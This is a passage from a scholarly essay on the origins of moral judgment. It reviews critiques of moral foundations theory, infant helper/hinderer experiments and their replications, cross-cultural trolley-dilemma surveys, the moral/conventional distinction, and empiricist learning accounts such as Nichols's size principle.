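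Critics complained that the list of foundations was arbitrary, and Graham and colleagues responded in 2013 with five criteria. A concern counts as a foundation if people judge third parties by it, react quickly and emotionally to violations, and share it across most cultures. There must also be evidence of innate preparedness, and an existing evolutionary theory must explain the concern's advantage. Fairness does well on most of these criteria, since people everywhere gossip about cheats and biologists already had a theory of how trading favours could evolve. Sanctity does worst, since Graham and colleagues knew of no sign of it in infants or other primates. They also knew of no sign of authority in infants, so the evidence had its largest gaps on innate preparedness, the criterion that bears most directly on whether the foundations are innate.

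The cultural criterion is also lenient, because it allows for societies that suppress a foundation. Hunter-gatherers are mostly egalitarian, which seems to count against an innate concern with authority. Graham and colleagues reply that these groups work hard to suppress males who try to dominate, and that hierarchies emerge rapidly once people take up farming. They may well be right, but if deference and organised resistance to deference both count as evidence for the foundation, it is hard to say what sort of society would count against it.

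The theory's creators have never claimed that the list is complete. In 2007 they offered $1,000 to anyone who could establish a new foundation or show that two should merge. Nobody won the full prize, but the theorists paid $500 each for three candidates: liberty, efficiency and ownership. Haidt has since proposed liberty, meaning resentment of bullies and oppressors, as a sixth foundation. In a comment reprinted on the blog Bet On It as *Haidt Responds*, he explained that the gap became obvious once he and his colleagues applied the theory to politics.

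### Questionnaires, vignettes and labelled text

Researchers who study language models have borrowed three kinds of tool from this work. The most widely used, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 30 items. In the first half, people rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the second half, they rate how far they agree with moral statements. A person's score for each of the five foundations is the average of their ratings on its items.

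Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), replaced the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire with a 36-item version, using data from 25 populations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They dropped the relevance ratings, which had confused some researchers, and split fairness into equality and proportionality. Equality is the concern that people get equal treatment and equal outcomes, for instance that everyone should earn about the same. Proportionality is the concern that people get what their contribution deserves, for instance that harder workers should end up with more money. Across 19 nations, the two scores had an average correlation of only 0.21, ranging from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. This low correlation is evidence against the argument Graham and colleagues had made ten years earlier,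 that equality was not a foundation but only the special case of fairness in which everyone has contributed equally.

Questionnaires are poorly suited to base models, which have no settled opinions to measure. Vignettes avoid part of this problem because they describe somebody else's behaviour. In 2015, Clifford and colleagues published a standard set of short scenarios, each of which violates one moral foundation or, as a control, only a social convention. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) expanded this set in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* and used it to find directions in models' activations, each contrasting violations of one foundation with violations of the other foundations or of social conventions.

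The third tool is text that someone has already sorted. Graham and colleagues used an early version, a dictionary of virtue and vice words, to compare the sermons of liberal and conservative churches. A newer version is a collection of Reddit posts that human readers have labelled by foundation. Yu and colleagues gave their models only the posts and used the labels to check the results. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) instead uses 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each of six foundations. Each pair matches a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, generated the pairs from handwritten examples. This method gives tight control over wording, but the sentences a model generates about loyalty, for example, may be tidier than anything people write on Reddit.

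### How well the factors hold across cultures

If the foundations are distinct, people's answers to the care items should rise and fall together, partly independently of their answers to the authority items. Factor analysis is the standard way to look for such clusters, called factors. A five-factor model fitted answers to the original questionnaire better than a one-factor model or a two-factor model with individualizing and binding groups. Researchers in several countries found the same ranking, but according to Atari and colleagues, the five-factor model fell short of the usual standards of fit in all of these studies.

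A comparison between countries also requires measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the underlying concern in the same way everywhere. Otherwise equal scores may mean different things. A 20-item version failed badly when tested for invariance in 27 countries. In each of the first nine countries analysed, the model implied a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations, which is impossible and usually means that the model has more factors than the answers can support. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, reached the opposite conclusion with data from 30 societies. Atari and colleagues object that this study sorted the societies into just two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD, which could easily hide differences within each group.

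The revised questionnaire does better. Its six-factor structure held up reasonably well in all 19 nations, although one common index of fit was 0.896, just below the 0.90 that many researchers require. Scores were comparable across nations for every foundation except purity, which is Atari and colleagues' name for sanctity. About 40% of the purity items' baseline levels varied between nations, above the accepted limit of 25%. The strongest purity items concern chastity and virginity, while an item about treating the body as a temple was more closely tied to authority than to purity. The purity scale seems to measure largely sexual restraint, which is narrower than the theory's idea of sanctity.

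The two larger groups are not universal either. Atari and colleagues describe earlier work in which Americans' answers formed two separate clusters, one for care and fairness and one for the binding foundations, while Iranians' answers formed a single dense network. The surveys support the view that people have several correlated moral concerns rather than a single one. They give much less support to any exact number of foundations, or to the idea that the concerns group the same way everywhere.

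### Harm alone, or seven kinds of cooperation

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein deny that there are several moral foundations. On their dyadic account, people judge an act wrong when they perceive an agent intentionally harming a victim who suffers, even if the harm is not real. The writer Sam Harris similarly argues that people who object to desecrating a Qur'an probably believe the sacrilege will bring harm on them or their community, in this world or the next.

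Graham and colleagues answer that this stretches "harm" until it covers anything people think is bad. They also cite evidence that the mind handles different violations differently. In a study by Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe, intent mattered a great deal when people judged an assault, but much less when they judged incest. This is hard to explain if every judgment uses the same template of an intentional agent and a suffering victim. The result is not decisive, because incest is also rarer and stranger than assault, and its strangeness could explain the difference.

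The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry instead proposes a longer list. His theory of morality as cooperation holds that moral rules are solutions to problems of cooperation that evolutionary game theory has identified. It has seven domains: family, group, reciprocity, bravery, deference, fairness and property. Relatives share genes, so helping family helps pass on one's own genes. Groups gain from acting together, which favours loyalty, and people who deal with each other repeatedly gain from returning favours. Fighting over resources is harmful, and there are four ways to settle such contests: a display of bravery, deference to the stronger side, a fair division, or respect for whoever already has the resource.

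These theories predict different structures. Moral foundations theory predicts that judgments will cluster into the individualizing and binding groups. Curry's theory separates duties to family from general kindness, and returning favours from dividing goods, and has no domain for purity. The dyadic account predicts that condemnation of every kind of violation will depend on perceived harm. It allows that people can tell treason from cruelty and still condemn both for the suffering they cause. Yu and colleagues count the separate directions they found in models as support for pluralism, but a better test of the dyadic account would vary the perceived harm in a story while keeping the kind of violation fixed, and see whether the verdict changes.

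### The dispute over modules

Haidt and Joseph originally described the foundations as modules, small mental programs that respond to social events with a flash of approval or disapproval. In 2011 Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland objected that the theory had not shown the foundations to be innate or modular. They argued that its proponents used both terms loosely and that the proposed modules did not fit what neuroscientists know about how the brain is organised and develops. They demanded that nativist claims at least agree with evidence from genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology, and dismissed anything less as "hand waving". They also thought the list of foundations was contrived, since industry and modesty seemed equally good candidates.

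Haidt and Joseph published a reply with a fuller account of modules, and Graham and colleagues returned to the argument in 2013. Part of the disagreement is over what "module" means. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had defined modules as automatic and encapsulated, meaning that information elsewhere in the mind cannot influence them. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, proposed a looser definition, which Graham and colleagues adopt, on which a module is any mechanism specialised for a function. Following the anthropologist Dan Sperber, Graham and colleagues add that the innate modules may be mainly for learning, and produce more specific ones as a child grows up. They also say that readers can reject the idea of modules altogether, as long as they accept that the moral mind has an innate first draft.

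They reject the demand that nativists name the genes involved. They argue that in 2008 nobody could find genes that together explained even 5% of the variation in human height, so we shouldn't expect to find genes for loyalty. The example is out of date, since by 2022 geneticists could account for about 40% of that variation in people of European ancestry. But this took some 12,000 genetic variants, so it is still unreasonable to require a nativist to name the genes.

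The reply does less to establish innateness. Graham and colleagues say the debate should now be about how moral knowledge is innate, not whether it is, because no psychologist still believes in a blank slate. But Prinz doesn't believe in one either, and he still denies that anything specifically moral is innate. Since moral foundations theory doesn't require modules, the two sides disagree about whether children learn some moral concerns more easily than general learning and emotion would lead us to expect. Only evidence about learning can show that they do.

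### From a pattern in data to an innate foundation

Graham and colleagues acknowledge that a widespread moral concern may not be innate. Every society has invented ways to carry water, and every society might also have invented turn-taking because it is a good way to share scarce things. They also acknowledge that they cannot measure foundations directly. They measure adults' morality after experience has shaped it, and from that they infer its innate starting point.

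Finding the foundations in text, or in a model trained on text, is even weaker evidence that they are innate, because a learner with no innate moral structure could pick up the categories from the adults who wrote the text. The researcher's choice of labels also limits the possible findings. If someone sorts sentences into five categories, a probe that separates them shows that the model represents the differences between them, but not that these five describe moral thought better than Curry's seven.

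Even a complete and correct list of foundations would not be a grammar, because it would have no rule for deriving a verdict from the facts of a case. If an accountant reports her employer's fraud, moral foundations theory identifies fairness and loyalty as the concerns in conflict and predicts that people who care more about loyalty will judge her more harshly. The theory also cannot distinguish Denise turning the trolley from Frank pushing the man, since both cases involve care and the same number of deaths. Both theories could be true, with the foundations determining which effects people regard as bad and a grammar determining when an agent may bring them about.

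## Evidence from infants and from people across cultures

Adults make moral judgments after decades of instruction, gossip and punishment, so their answers alone are weak evidence of where those judgments began. Some psychologists therefore study babies, who have had little time to learn about right and wrong. Others compare adults who grew up under very different rules, reasoning that whatever they share is less likely to come from a particular upbringing. But babies cannot explain their preferences, and adults everywhere might agree because they have all learned the same thing from ordinary life.

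### Helpers and hinderers

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a steep hill and failed. Sometimes a second shape, the helper, pushed the climber up, and sometimes a third, the hinderer, pushed it down. An experimenter then offered the babies the helper and the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies had no such preference when one shape pushed a lifeless object up and the other pushed it down, so they did not simply like upward pushing. In another experiment, most babies preferred the helper to a neutral shape, and the neutral shape to the hinderer.

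*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (Damian Scarf and colleagues, 2012) offers a simpler explanation. The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, and babies might like whichever shape they associated with the bouncing. When the climber bounced at the bottom of the hill instead, babies preferred the hinderer. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) that babies choose the helper if the climber gazes towards the top, which makes its goal clear.

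Both sides of this exchange assumed that babies shown the original display would choose the helper, but other laboratories had trouble finding the preference at all. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) tried twice to reproduce a related experiment in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another open a box. Both attempts failed, although one followed the published method as closely as possible. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) used the hill display again, with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper, exactly the number expected by chance.

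*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, reports the largest test of whether infants prefer helpers, run by ManyBabies 4, a collaboration of 37 laboratories on five continents. The laboratories tested 1,018 babies and, after exclusions, kept 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. In the social condition, 49.34% chose the helper over the hinderer. When the shapes pushed a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance, and the two did not differ reliably from each other. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the preference for helpers in this display is weaker than earlier studies had estimated, develops later, or does not exist.

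Hamlin helped to run and publish this replication. Michael Frank, another collaborator, offered two possible explanations in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). The first is that the original result was a false positive or came from a confound. The second is that the preference is real but researchers do not know how to elicit it reliably. All 37 laboratories used the same videos, which some people thought were too fast for babies to follow. An earlier ManyBabies project had found that results varied much more with the method than with the group of babies tested. Frank admits that the second explanation is uncomfortable, since many of the field's experts designed the videos together.

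Defenders of the original finding point to the wider literature. *The Study of Early Social Evaluation*, a response to the failed replications, reviews evidence that infants also react to physical harm, comforting, imitation and the division of resources, and that they show this in ways other than reaching. A 2018 meta-analysis by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian estimated that about two in three infants prefer the prosocial character. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, say that the average preference remains robust even when the failures are included. In their own experiment, 24 babies watched over a video call as one rabbit puppet returned a bear's ball and another ran off with it. Afterwards, 22 of them looked longer at the helpful rabbit. The setting may matter, though nobody yet understands how. The description of *Moral kombat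 (with Kiley Hamlin)*, a 2026 episode of the podcast It's Innate, mentions that Hamlin has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in the laboratory but not online.

An average over many small studies is only as reliable as those studies, and laboratories are more likely to publish positive results than null ones. For the hill display, the large preregistered trial should therefore count for more than the average. Its results make it very unlikely that nearly all babies prefer helpers in every reasonable version of the scene, as the 2007 results had suggested. A weaker preference that depends on the display is still possible.

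### Five-day-old babies

Babies who show a robust preference at six months could still have learned it since birth. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, therefore tested babies about five days old at a hospital in Catania. The newborns saw two looping animations side by side. In one, a grey ball tried to climb a slope and a second ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed it to the bottom. Of 18 newborns, 14 looked longer at the helping animation, and the average looking times were 45.6 seconds for the helping animation and 30.1 for the hindering one. When the first ball was inert, only 6 of another 18 newborns looked longer at the upward push.

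In a preregistered repeat of the social condition, 14 of 18 newborns again looked longer at the helping. The team had also planned to repeat the condition with the inert ball, but the lead researcher changed universities and lost access to newborns. The missing repeat matters because the original control was less neutral than it appears from the totals. On the first of its two trials, newborns looked at the downward push for 22.8 seconds and the upward one for 12.9. The motion alone evidently affected where they looked, though in the opposite direction from the social condition. The sample of 18 is also small, and nobody outside the original team has yet reported the same result.

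If the result holds up, learning is a poor explanation for it, because five-day-olds have hardly seen anyone help or hinder anyone, and a fetus cannot see either. It is unclear whether the newborns responded to anything moral. In the paper's first experiment, newborns saw one ball either approach another or back away from it, and 14 of 18 looked longer at the approach, which Geraci and colleagues describe as having no moral content. A tendency to look at agents that move together or share a direction could explain both experiments. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a moral preference from a social one with their data.

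### What a preference for helpers would show

If babies reliably prefer helpers, this would show that they can tell helping from hindering and are drawn to the one who helps. A helpless creature has good reason to prefer helpful company, whether or not it thinks hindering is wrong, so the finding would be compatible with Prinz's empiricism. It would also be compatible with innate moral principles, but it would not support them over Prinz's empiricism, because the puppet shows do not test whether babies apply any rule about means, consent or side effects.

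*Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) raises another possibility, that babies take an act of help as a sign that the helper is attached to that particular recipient. If they expect the helpful rabbit to be nice only to the bear, they have learned about a friendship rather than judged the rabbit's character. One way to tell these explanations apart is to see whether babies expect the helper to treat a stranger well, and Woo and colleagues cite several studies in which they seem to.

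In two further experiments, Woo and colleagues had one puppet behave out of character once in five appearances. When the odd act came last, 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the more helpful puppet, and one planned analysis found a preference while others did not. When the odd act came first, babies showed no sign of a preference. These results are hard to explain whether babies keep track of character or merely associate each puppet with pleasant or unpleasant events, because in either case they should still prefer a puppet that helped four times out of five.

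Experience also seems to affect what infants expect. *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which one-year-olds with siblings had stronger expectations of fair division than those without. An empiricist would predict this, because siblings give children a lot of practice in sharing. We would expect the same result if children are innately prepared to pick up norms but need other people to learn them from. The result would be unexpected only under the nativist view that expectations of fairness arrive fully formed.

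### The Moral Sense Test

The infant studies concern simple preferences, so the evidence for detailed moral principles has come mainly from adults. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) presented the trolley cases to several thousand visitors to the Moral Sense Test website. About 85% thought it was permissible for Denise to turn the trolley, and about 12% thought it was permissible for Frank to push the man. The much smaller gap between Ned and Oscar, whose cases use a looped track to isolate means from side effects, comes from the same survey.

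The researchers then asked people who had judged a pair of cases differently to explain why. They accepted any real difference between the two stories as an explanation, but most people still failed to give one. Hauser and colleagues took this as a sign that the principle of double effect may be operative knowledge. The result counts against the idea that people learn the principle as an explicit rule and then apply it. But people also learn many things they can't explain, such as how close to stand to a stranger, so a principle they can't state need not be innate.

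Answers varied little with respondents' sex, age, education or religion, though only "within the limited range of our sample population". In a companion study on the same website, *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006), most participants came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and a quarter had studied moral philosophy. People who share a language, a legal tradition and many of the same films could easily have learned the same principle.

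Harvard University found Hauser responsible for scientific misconduct in 2010, and in 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity reported that he had fabricated and falsified data. Those findings concerned work other than the trolley surveys, mainly experiments on monkeys. Other teams have since reproduced the main pattern of the surveys on a much larger scale.

### Trolleys in other countries

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) used versions of Denise's, Ned's and Frank's cases in ten languages. Overall, 81% of participants approved of turning the trolley onto a side track, 72% of turning it onto the loop, and 51% of pushing the man. The order was the same in every country. This is one of the most consistent results in moral psychology, although all participants had internet access and had chosen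 to visit a website about moral dilemmas.

The order of the approval rates supports a moral grammar better than the sizes of the gaps between them do. The man's body stops the trolley in both the loop and footbridge cases, so Mikhail's rule forbids both acts. Yet approval differed by 21 percentage points between those two cases and by only 9 between the loop and the ordinary side track, even though the rule distinguishes only the second pair. People across the world appear to distinguish means from side effects, but to be troubled more by something else about pushing a man off a bridge.

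In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated the personal-force experiments of Greene and Cushman with 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they sorted into Eastern, Southern and Western groups. In all three groups, people disapproved more when the agent used muscular force on the victim. In the Western group, this effect was larger when the victim was a means to the rescue, as in the original American experiments. In the Eastern and Southern groups, the evidence for this difference depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

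A dislike of harming people with one's own muscles therefore has the best claim to be universal. This supports innate emotional dispositions more than innate principles, and an empiricist can explain it without either, since children everywhere learn early that shoving people gets them into trouble. People's willingness to act on the dislike also varies. Awad's team found that people were more reluctant to approve of the push in countries where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. They suggested that someone who endorses pushing a man to his death looks like a risky friend, and that this reputation does more harm where friends are hard to replace.

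In a smaller study, *Mayan morality*, Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser (2010) presented dilemmas in the Tseltal language to villagers in rural Mexico, who seldom appear in web surveys. The villagers judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect, but unlike most people in web surveys, they did not judge harmful actions to be worse than harmful omissions. Follow-up questions suggested that they had understood the stories and saw actions as more causal than omissions. If this result is right, the means distinction is more likely to be innate than the action distinction, which at least some communities seem not to make.

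### How much intentions matter

Every version of moral grammar gives intention a central place. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) examined this assumption in ten societies. Eight were small-scale communities of foragers, herders or farmers, including the Himba of Namibia and the Hadza. The other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. The researchers told 322 people stories about theft, physical harm, the poisoning of a water supply and the breaking of a food taboo, and varied whether the person in the story had acted deliberately or by mistake.

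Intentions affected moral judgments to some degree in every community studied, but the size of the effect varied greatly. They mattered most in the two Western communities and least on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, where people judged deliberate and accidental wrongs much alike. The effect also depended on the kind of wrong, so a community might excuse an accidental theft more readily than an accidental poisoning. Barrett's team suggested that Western law's heavy emphasis on intention may be a fairly recent cultural development.

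Yasawans can think about intentions, though their culture discourages speculation about what other people are thinking. In *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019) tried to counteract this with an exercise that made participants think about people's thoughts. Without the exercise, Yasawan participants judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. After it, they judged the failed attempts more harshly.

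A defender of moral grammar might say that the first pattern reflects performance and the second partly reveals competence. But drawing attention to one feature of a story could give that feature more weight in almost any system of judgment, learned or innate. The variation fits better with the view that people are innately disposed to acquire norms and that their community supplies much of the content, including how far good intentions excuse a bad result. An empiricist would agree about the content and would attribute the ability to understand intentions to general social intelligence.

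### Rules of cooperation in 256 societies

Survey respondents judge examples chosen by the researcher, whereas ethnographies, the descriptions that anthropologists write after living in a community, record some of the rules that people talk about unprompted. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for the seven kinds of cooperative behaviour in Curry's theory. They found 962 passages containing a moral evaluation of one of these behaviours, and the evaluation was positive in 961. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where stealing openly from others could win admiration as a display of dominance. In that case, two of the seven behaviours, bravery and respect for property, were in conflict.

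Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used automated word counts to extend the search to another 196 societies. They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven behaviours, checked its results against the earlier hand coding, and applied it to ethnographic passages about morality. Most of the seven appeared in most societies and in every region. But word counts are weaker evidence than the original coding, because a passage that mentions bravery does not necessarily praise it.

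This work makes it hard to believe that morality varies without limit, but it is much weaker evidence about whether morality is innate. The results fit Curry's evolutionary explanation, but Prinz's view that every stable society must develop some such rules predicts the same results. Every society faces problems of cooperation, and one that despised bravery, loyalty and the return of favours would not last long. The records also contain little information about how people rank the rules, and much moral disagreement is about ranking, such as whether to report a brother who has stolen from the village.

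### Moral rules and conventions

The distinction between moral rules and conventions is perhaps the best candidate for a universal specific to morality. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues asked children about breaches such as hitting a classmate and wearing pyjamas to school. Children as young as three or four tended to say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, and wrong in other schools too, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it. They also regarded the moral breaches as more serious, and older children explained why they were wrong by citing harm, fairness or rights rather than a rule.

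Nativists have cited these findings because children seem to distinguish moral rules from conventions early and without explicit teaching. This seems to support an innate readiness to treat certain content, especially harm, as moral. Turiel is not a nativist of this kind. He thinks children construct the distinction from experience, since a blow makes someone cry whatever the teacher says, while wearing pyjamas upsets people only if a rule forbids it. Adults' reactions give children further evidence, because parents are likely to point to the victim when a child hits someone and to the rule when a child breaks a convention.

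Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) argued in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* that the line between moral and conventional rules may not be where Turiel put it. They noted that most earlier studies had used playground offences, and they asked adults about a wider range of harms in an online survey. In one story, a ship's officer whips a sailor for being drunk on watch. About half of the participants found this acceptable if it happened 300 years ago, when whipping was a common punishment at sea, but hardly any found it acceptable today. Many also thought it more acceptable for military instructors to abuse trainees physically if their superiors had approved of it. Both acts are plainly harmful, yet many participants thought their acceptability depended on time, place and authority, much as Turiel's children thought about pyjamas.

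Paulo Sousa and others have replied that people treat harm as wrong regardless of authority only when they see it as unjust, and that participants may not have seen the historical whipping that way. A sailor of the time might have accepted the risk of whipping when he signed on. This defence is plausible for the ship case but less so for the trainee case. It also makes the distinction harder to test, because researchers must know beforehand which harms a person considers unjust.

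The distinction between moral and conventional rules also fails because people treat some apparently conventional rules as more than conventions. Richard Shweder's team found that people in Bhubaneswar regarded many rules about food, dress and widowhood as binding on everyone. Shaun Nichols found that American children and adults thought some disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as spitting in one's glass before drinking from it, were wrong even if the host permitted them. Nichols argues that people treat a rule as more than a convention when breaking it provokes a strong emotion. On that account, children don't need an innate category of the moral, only the learned rules of their community and emotions such as disgust and distress at suffering, which an empiricist can accept as innate.

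## Whether moral rules can be learned from experience or from text

Children seem to distinguish kinds of wrongdoing early, and adults distinguish means from side effects without being able to say so. Neither fact supports nativism if ordinary experience could have taught people these distinctions. Chomsky had met the same problem with grammar, and he argued that the speech children hear contains too little evidence for the rules they end up with. Linguists call this the poverty of the stimulus. Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail apply the argument to morality, roughly as follows:

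1. At an early age, children already judge by some moral rule or distinction.
2. What they have seen and heard by then fits many other rules equally well.
3. General-purpose learning could not select the right rule on such evidence.
4. So something innate and specific to morality must narrow down the rules that children consider.

Prinz rejects the conclusion but thinks this is the kind of argument nativists should be making. The first three steps are claims about children that researchers can check. The fourth also requires that whatever narrows the choice be specific to morality, rather than part of how people understand actions in general.

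### What adults teach without explaining it

Dwyer's example is the distinction between moral rules and conventions, which she thinks children grasp at age two or three. She argues that parents don't explain the distinction and that they punish breaches of both. Parenting styles also vary widely, yet children all over the world reach the same understanding.

Prinz replies that parents punish breaches of moral rules and conventions differently. Studies of parents with three-year-olds found that they tend to assert their power and appeal to rights when a child breaks a moral rule, and to explain the social order when a child breaks a convention. Researchers have seen similar differences in Japan and India. Other children also ridicule a child in pyjamas but get furious at one who starts fights. At a party with four 18-month-olds, Prinz noticed that none of them showed remorse after hurting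 another, while their parents scolded them angrily, sat them in the corner and made them say sorry. No parent got angry about manners. A child could sort many rules correctly just by noticing how angry people became. But the studies start at about the age when Dwyer says children already know the distinction, so Prinz has to presume that parents behave this way earlier.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whom Rex and Abrantes group with Prinz as a constructivist critic of nativism, makes a broader point about the second step. In a 2010 paper, he agreed that moral thinking develops reliably and is probably an adaptation, but argued that it develops reliably because adults organise the environment in which children learn. They tell stories with villains, set up games with rules, and comment on who was mean to whom. If he is right, counting explicit moral lessons underestimates the evidence children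 receive, because earlier generations have arranged much of childhood to make the lessons easy to find.

Dwyer could answer that no child sees an example of every wrong. A child may learn from experience not to bully, but not that embezzlement and axe murder are wrong. Prinz thinks children can extend "don't hurt people" to axe murder. He predicts that they will guess badly where generalising is harder, as with rules about rank or sex. He challenges nativists to find an inference that children reliably make despite insufficient instruction, and says he knows of none.

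The second step of the argument is most plausible for the fine distinctions in Mikhail's grammar, and less plausible for Dwyer's example. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of conversations between parents and children in which explicit moral instruction was rare and mostly took the form of "no!" or "don't!". Yet children have a fairly subtle understanding of rules by the age of three. Hardly any parent teaches a three-year-old distinctions such as whether a rule against causing harm also forbids letting it happen.

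Prinz also discusses Victor, a boy of about 12 who came out of a French forest in 1799, apparently without any moral teaching. The physician Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard took charge of him and later tested whether he had a sense of justice. After Victor had done his lessons well, Itard dragged him towards a dark closet where he had sometimes shut the boy up before. Victor, who had always accepted punishment he deserved, fought back and bit him. Itard called this "incontestable proof" that Victor could tell justice from injustice. But Itard had by then spent a long time punishing Victor for stealing, so the boy was no longer untaught. Victor was also prone to tantrums and had come to expect praise after lessons, and Prinz points out that even rats can react violently when punishment replaces an expected reward.

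### Emotional training

Prinz argues that morality is a by-product of capacities that evolved for other purposes. In his account, caregivers use a child's ordinary fears and attachments to create guilt. He adds that people have emotions about emotions. For example, they are angrier with someone who does harm cheerfully than with someone who regrets it. A society can therefore train how its members feel as well as how they behave. People may also be born with habits such as returning favours and avoiding incest, but these become moral only when people feel guilty about their own lapses and indignant about other people's. Humans are clever enough to see that they can gain by stealing, so every society has a reason to train its members this way. Prinz compares morality to religion, which also appears in every society but which most researchers explain without an innate faculty for religion.

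Evidence from psychopaths provides some support for this account. Psychopaths respond weakly to fear conditioning and have trouble recognising sad, angry or disgusted faces. If children acquire moral rules by learning to feel bad about what adults punish, people who barely feel the punishment should learn the rules poorly, and psychopaths appear to. A nativist could reply that an innate moral faculty also needs working emotions, so the evidence fits both views.

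Emotional training explains why a child cares about a rule better than it explains what the child thinks the rule covers. A girl who is scolded five times for hitting may come to feel bad about hitting, but she doesn't learn from those scoldings whether she should also feel bad about standing by while her brother hits someone.

### The size principle

The philosopher Shaun Nichols, in *Rational rules* (2021), agrees with nativists that moral rules are subtle, but argues that children have enough evidence to learn them by general-purpose statistical inference. He relies mainly on the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn the meanings of words.

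May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the principle with dice. A friend picks a die at random from a set with between six and ten sides, rolls it 12 times and never gets more than a five. Any die in the set could have produced those rolls, but a ten-sided die would almost certainly have landed on a higher number at least once. A six-sided die was about 460 times as likely as a ten-sided one to produce that exact series of rolls.

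Partington and colleagues write the principle as

p(D | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ,

where h is a candidate rule, D is a set of n observed violations, and size(h) measures how many possible violations the rule covers. The formula assumes that the examples are a random sample of those violations. A broad rule spreads its probability over more cases, so it gives less to each case that actually turns up.

Suppose a father scolds his daughter about toys on the stairs. She could interpret the rule narrowly, as forbidding her to put toys there, or broadly, as forbidding her to leave toys there, whoever put them there. Every violation of the narrow rule also violates the broad one. Suppose the narrow rule covers 100 possible cases and the broad rule 200, and she has heard five scoldings, all for toys she put there herself. These examples have a probability of (1/100)⁵ under the narrow rule and (1/200)⁵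 under the broad one, so they are 2⁵, or 32, times as likely under the narrow rule. If she started with no preference between the rules, she should now be about 97% confident in the narrow one.

Under the broad rule, about half of the scoldings should have been for walking past somebody else's toys, so the chance of five in a row without one is 1 in 32. But a single scolding for walking past somebody else's toys would eliminate the narrow rule, however many earlier examples had supported it.

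Nichols uses the examples children hear to explain why people take many moral rules to forbid doing something but not allowing it. Recorded conversations suggest that adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. A child who hears only such examples should conclude that "don't break promises" means she shouldn't break her own promises, not that she should minimise broken promises in the world.

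The same reasoning could let a general learner acquire the distinction between means and side effects, which is central to Mikhail's grammar, without ever being told about it. A boy might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or he might set off the fire alarm knowing that the noise will make her cry. He foresees her crying in both cases but intends it only in the first. Intended harms are therefore a subset of foreseen harms, and if all the violations a child hears about are intentional, the size principle favours a rule against intended harm only.

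### Experiments with invented rules

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed that people learn moral rules by rational inference from examples, as an alternative to explanations based on emotion or innate grammar. In the experiments, described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. If every example showed a person causing an outcome, participants applied the rule only to people who caused such outcomes. They counted failing to prevent an outcome as a violation only if the examples had included such failures.

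Participants needed only one example of a person intentionally causing the outcome to draw the narrow conclusion. The size principle alone does not easily explain this, because in the toy example a single scolding would favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. The participants must have started with a preference for narrow rules, or with a much smaller estimate of how many cases the narrow rule covers. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, acknowledge that the preference might be innate. They suggest instead that people learn an overhypothesis, a general expectation about what rules are like, because most of the rules they have learned forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it.

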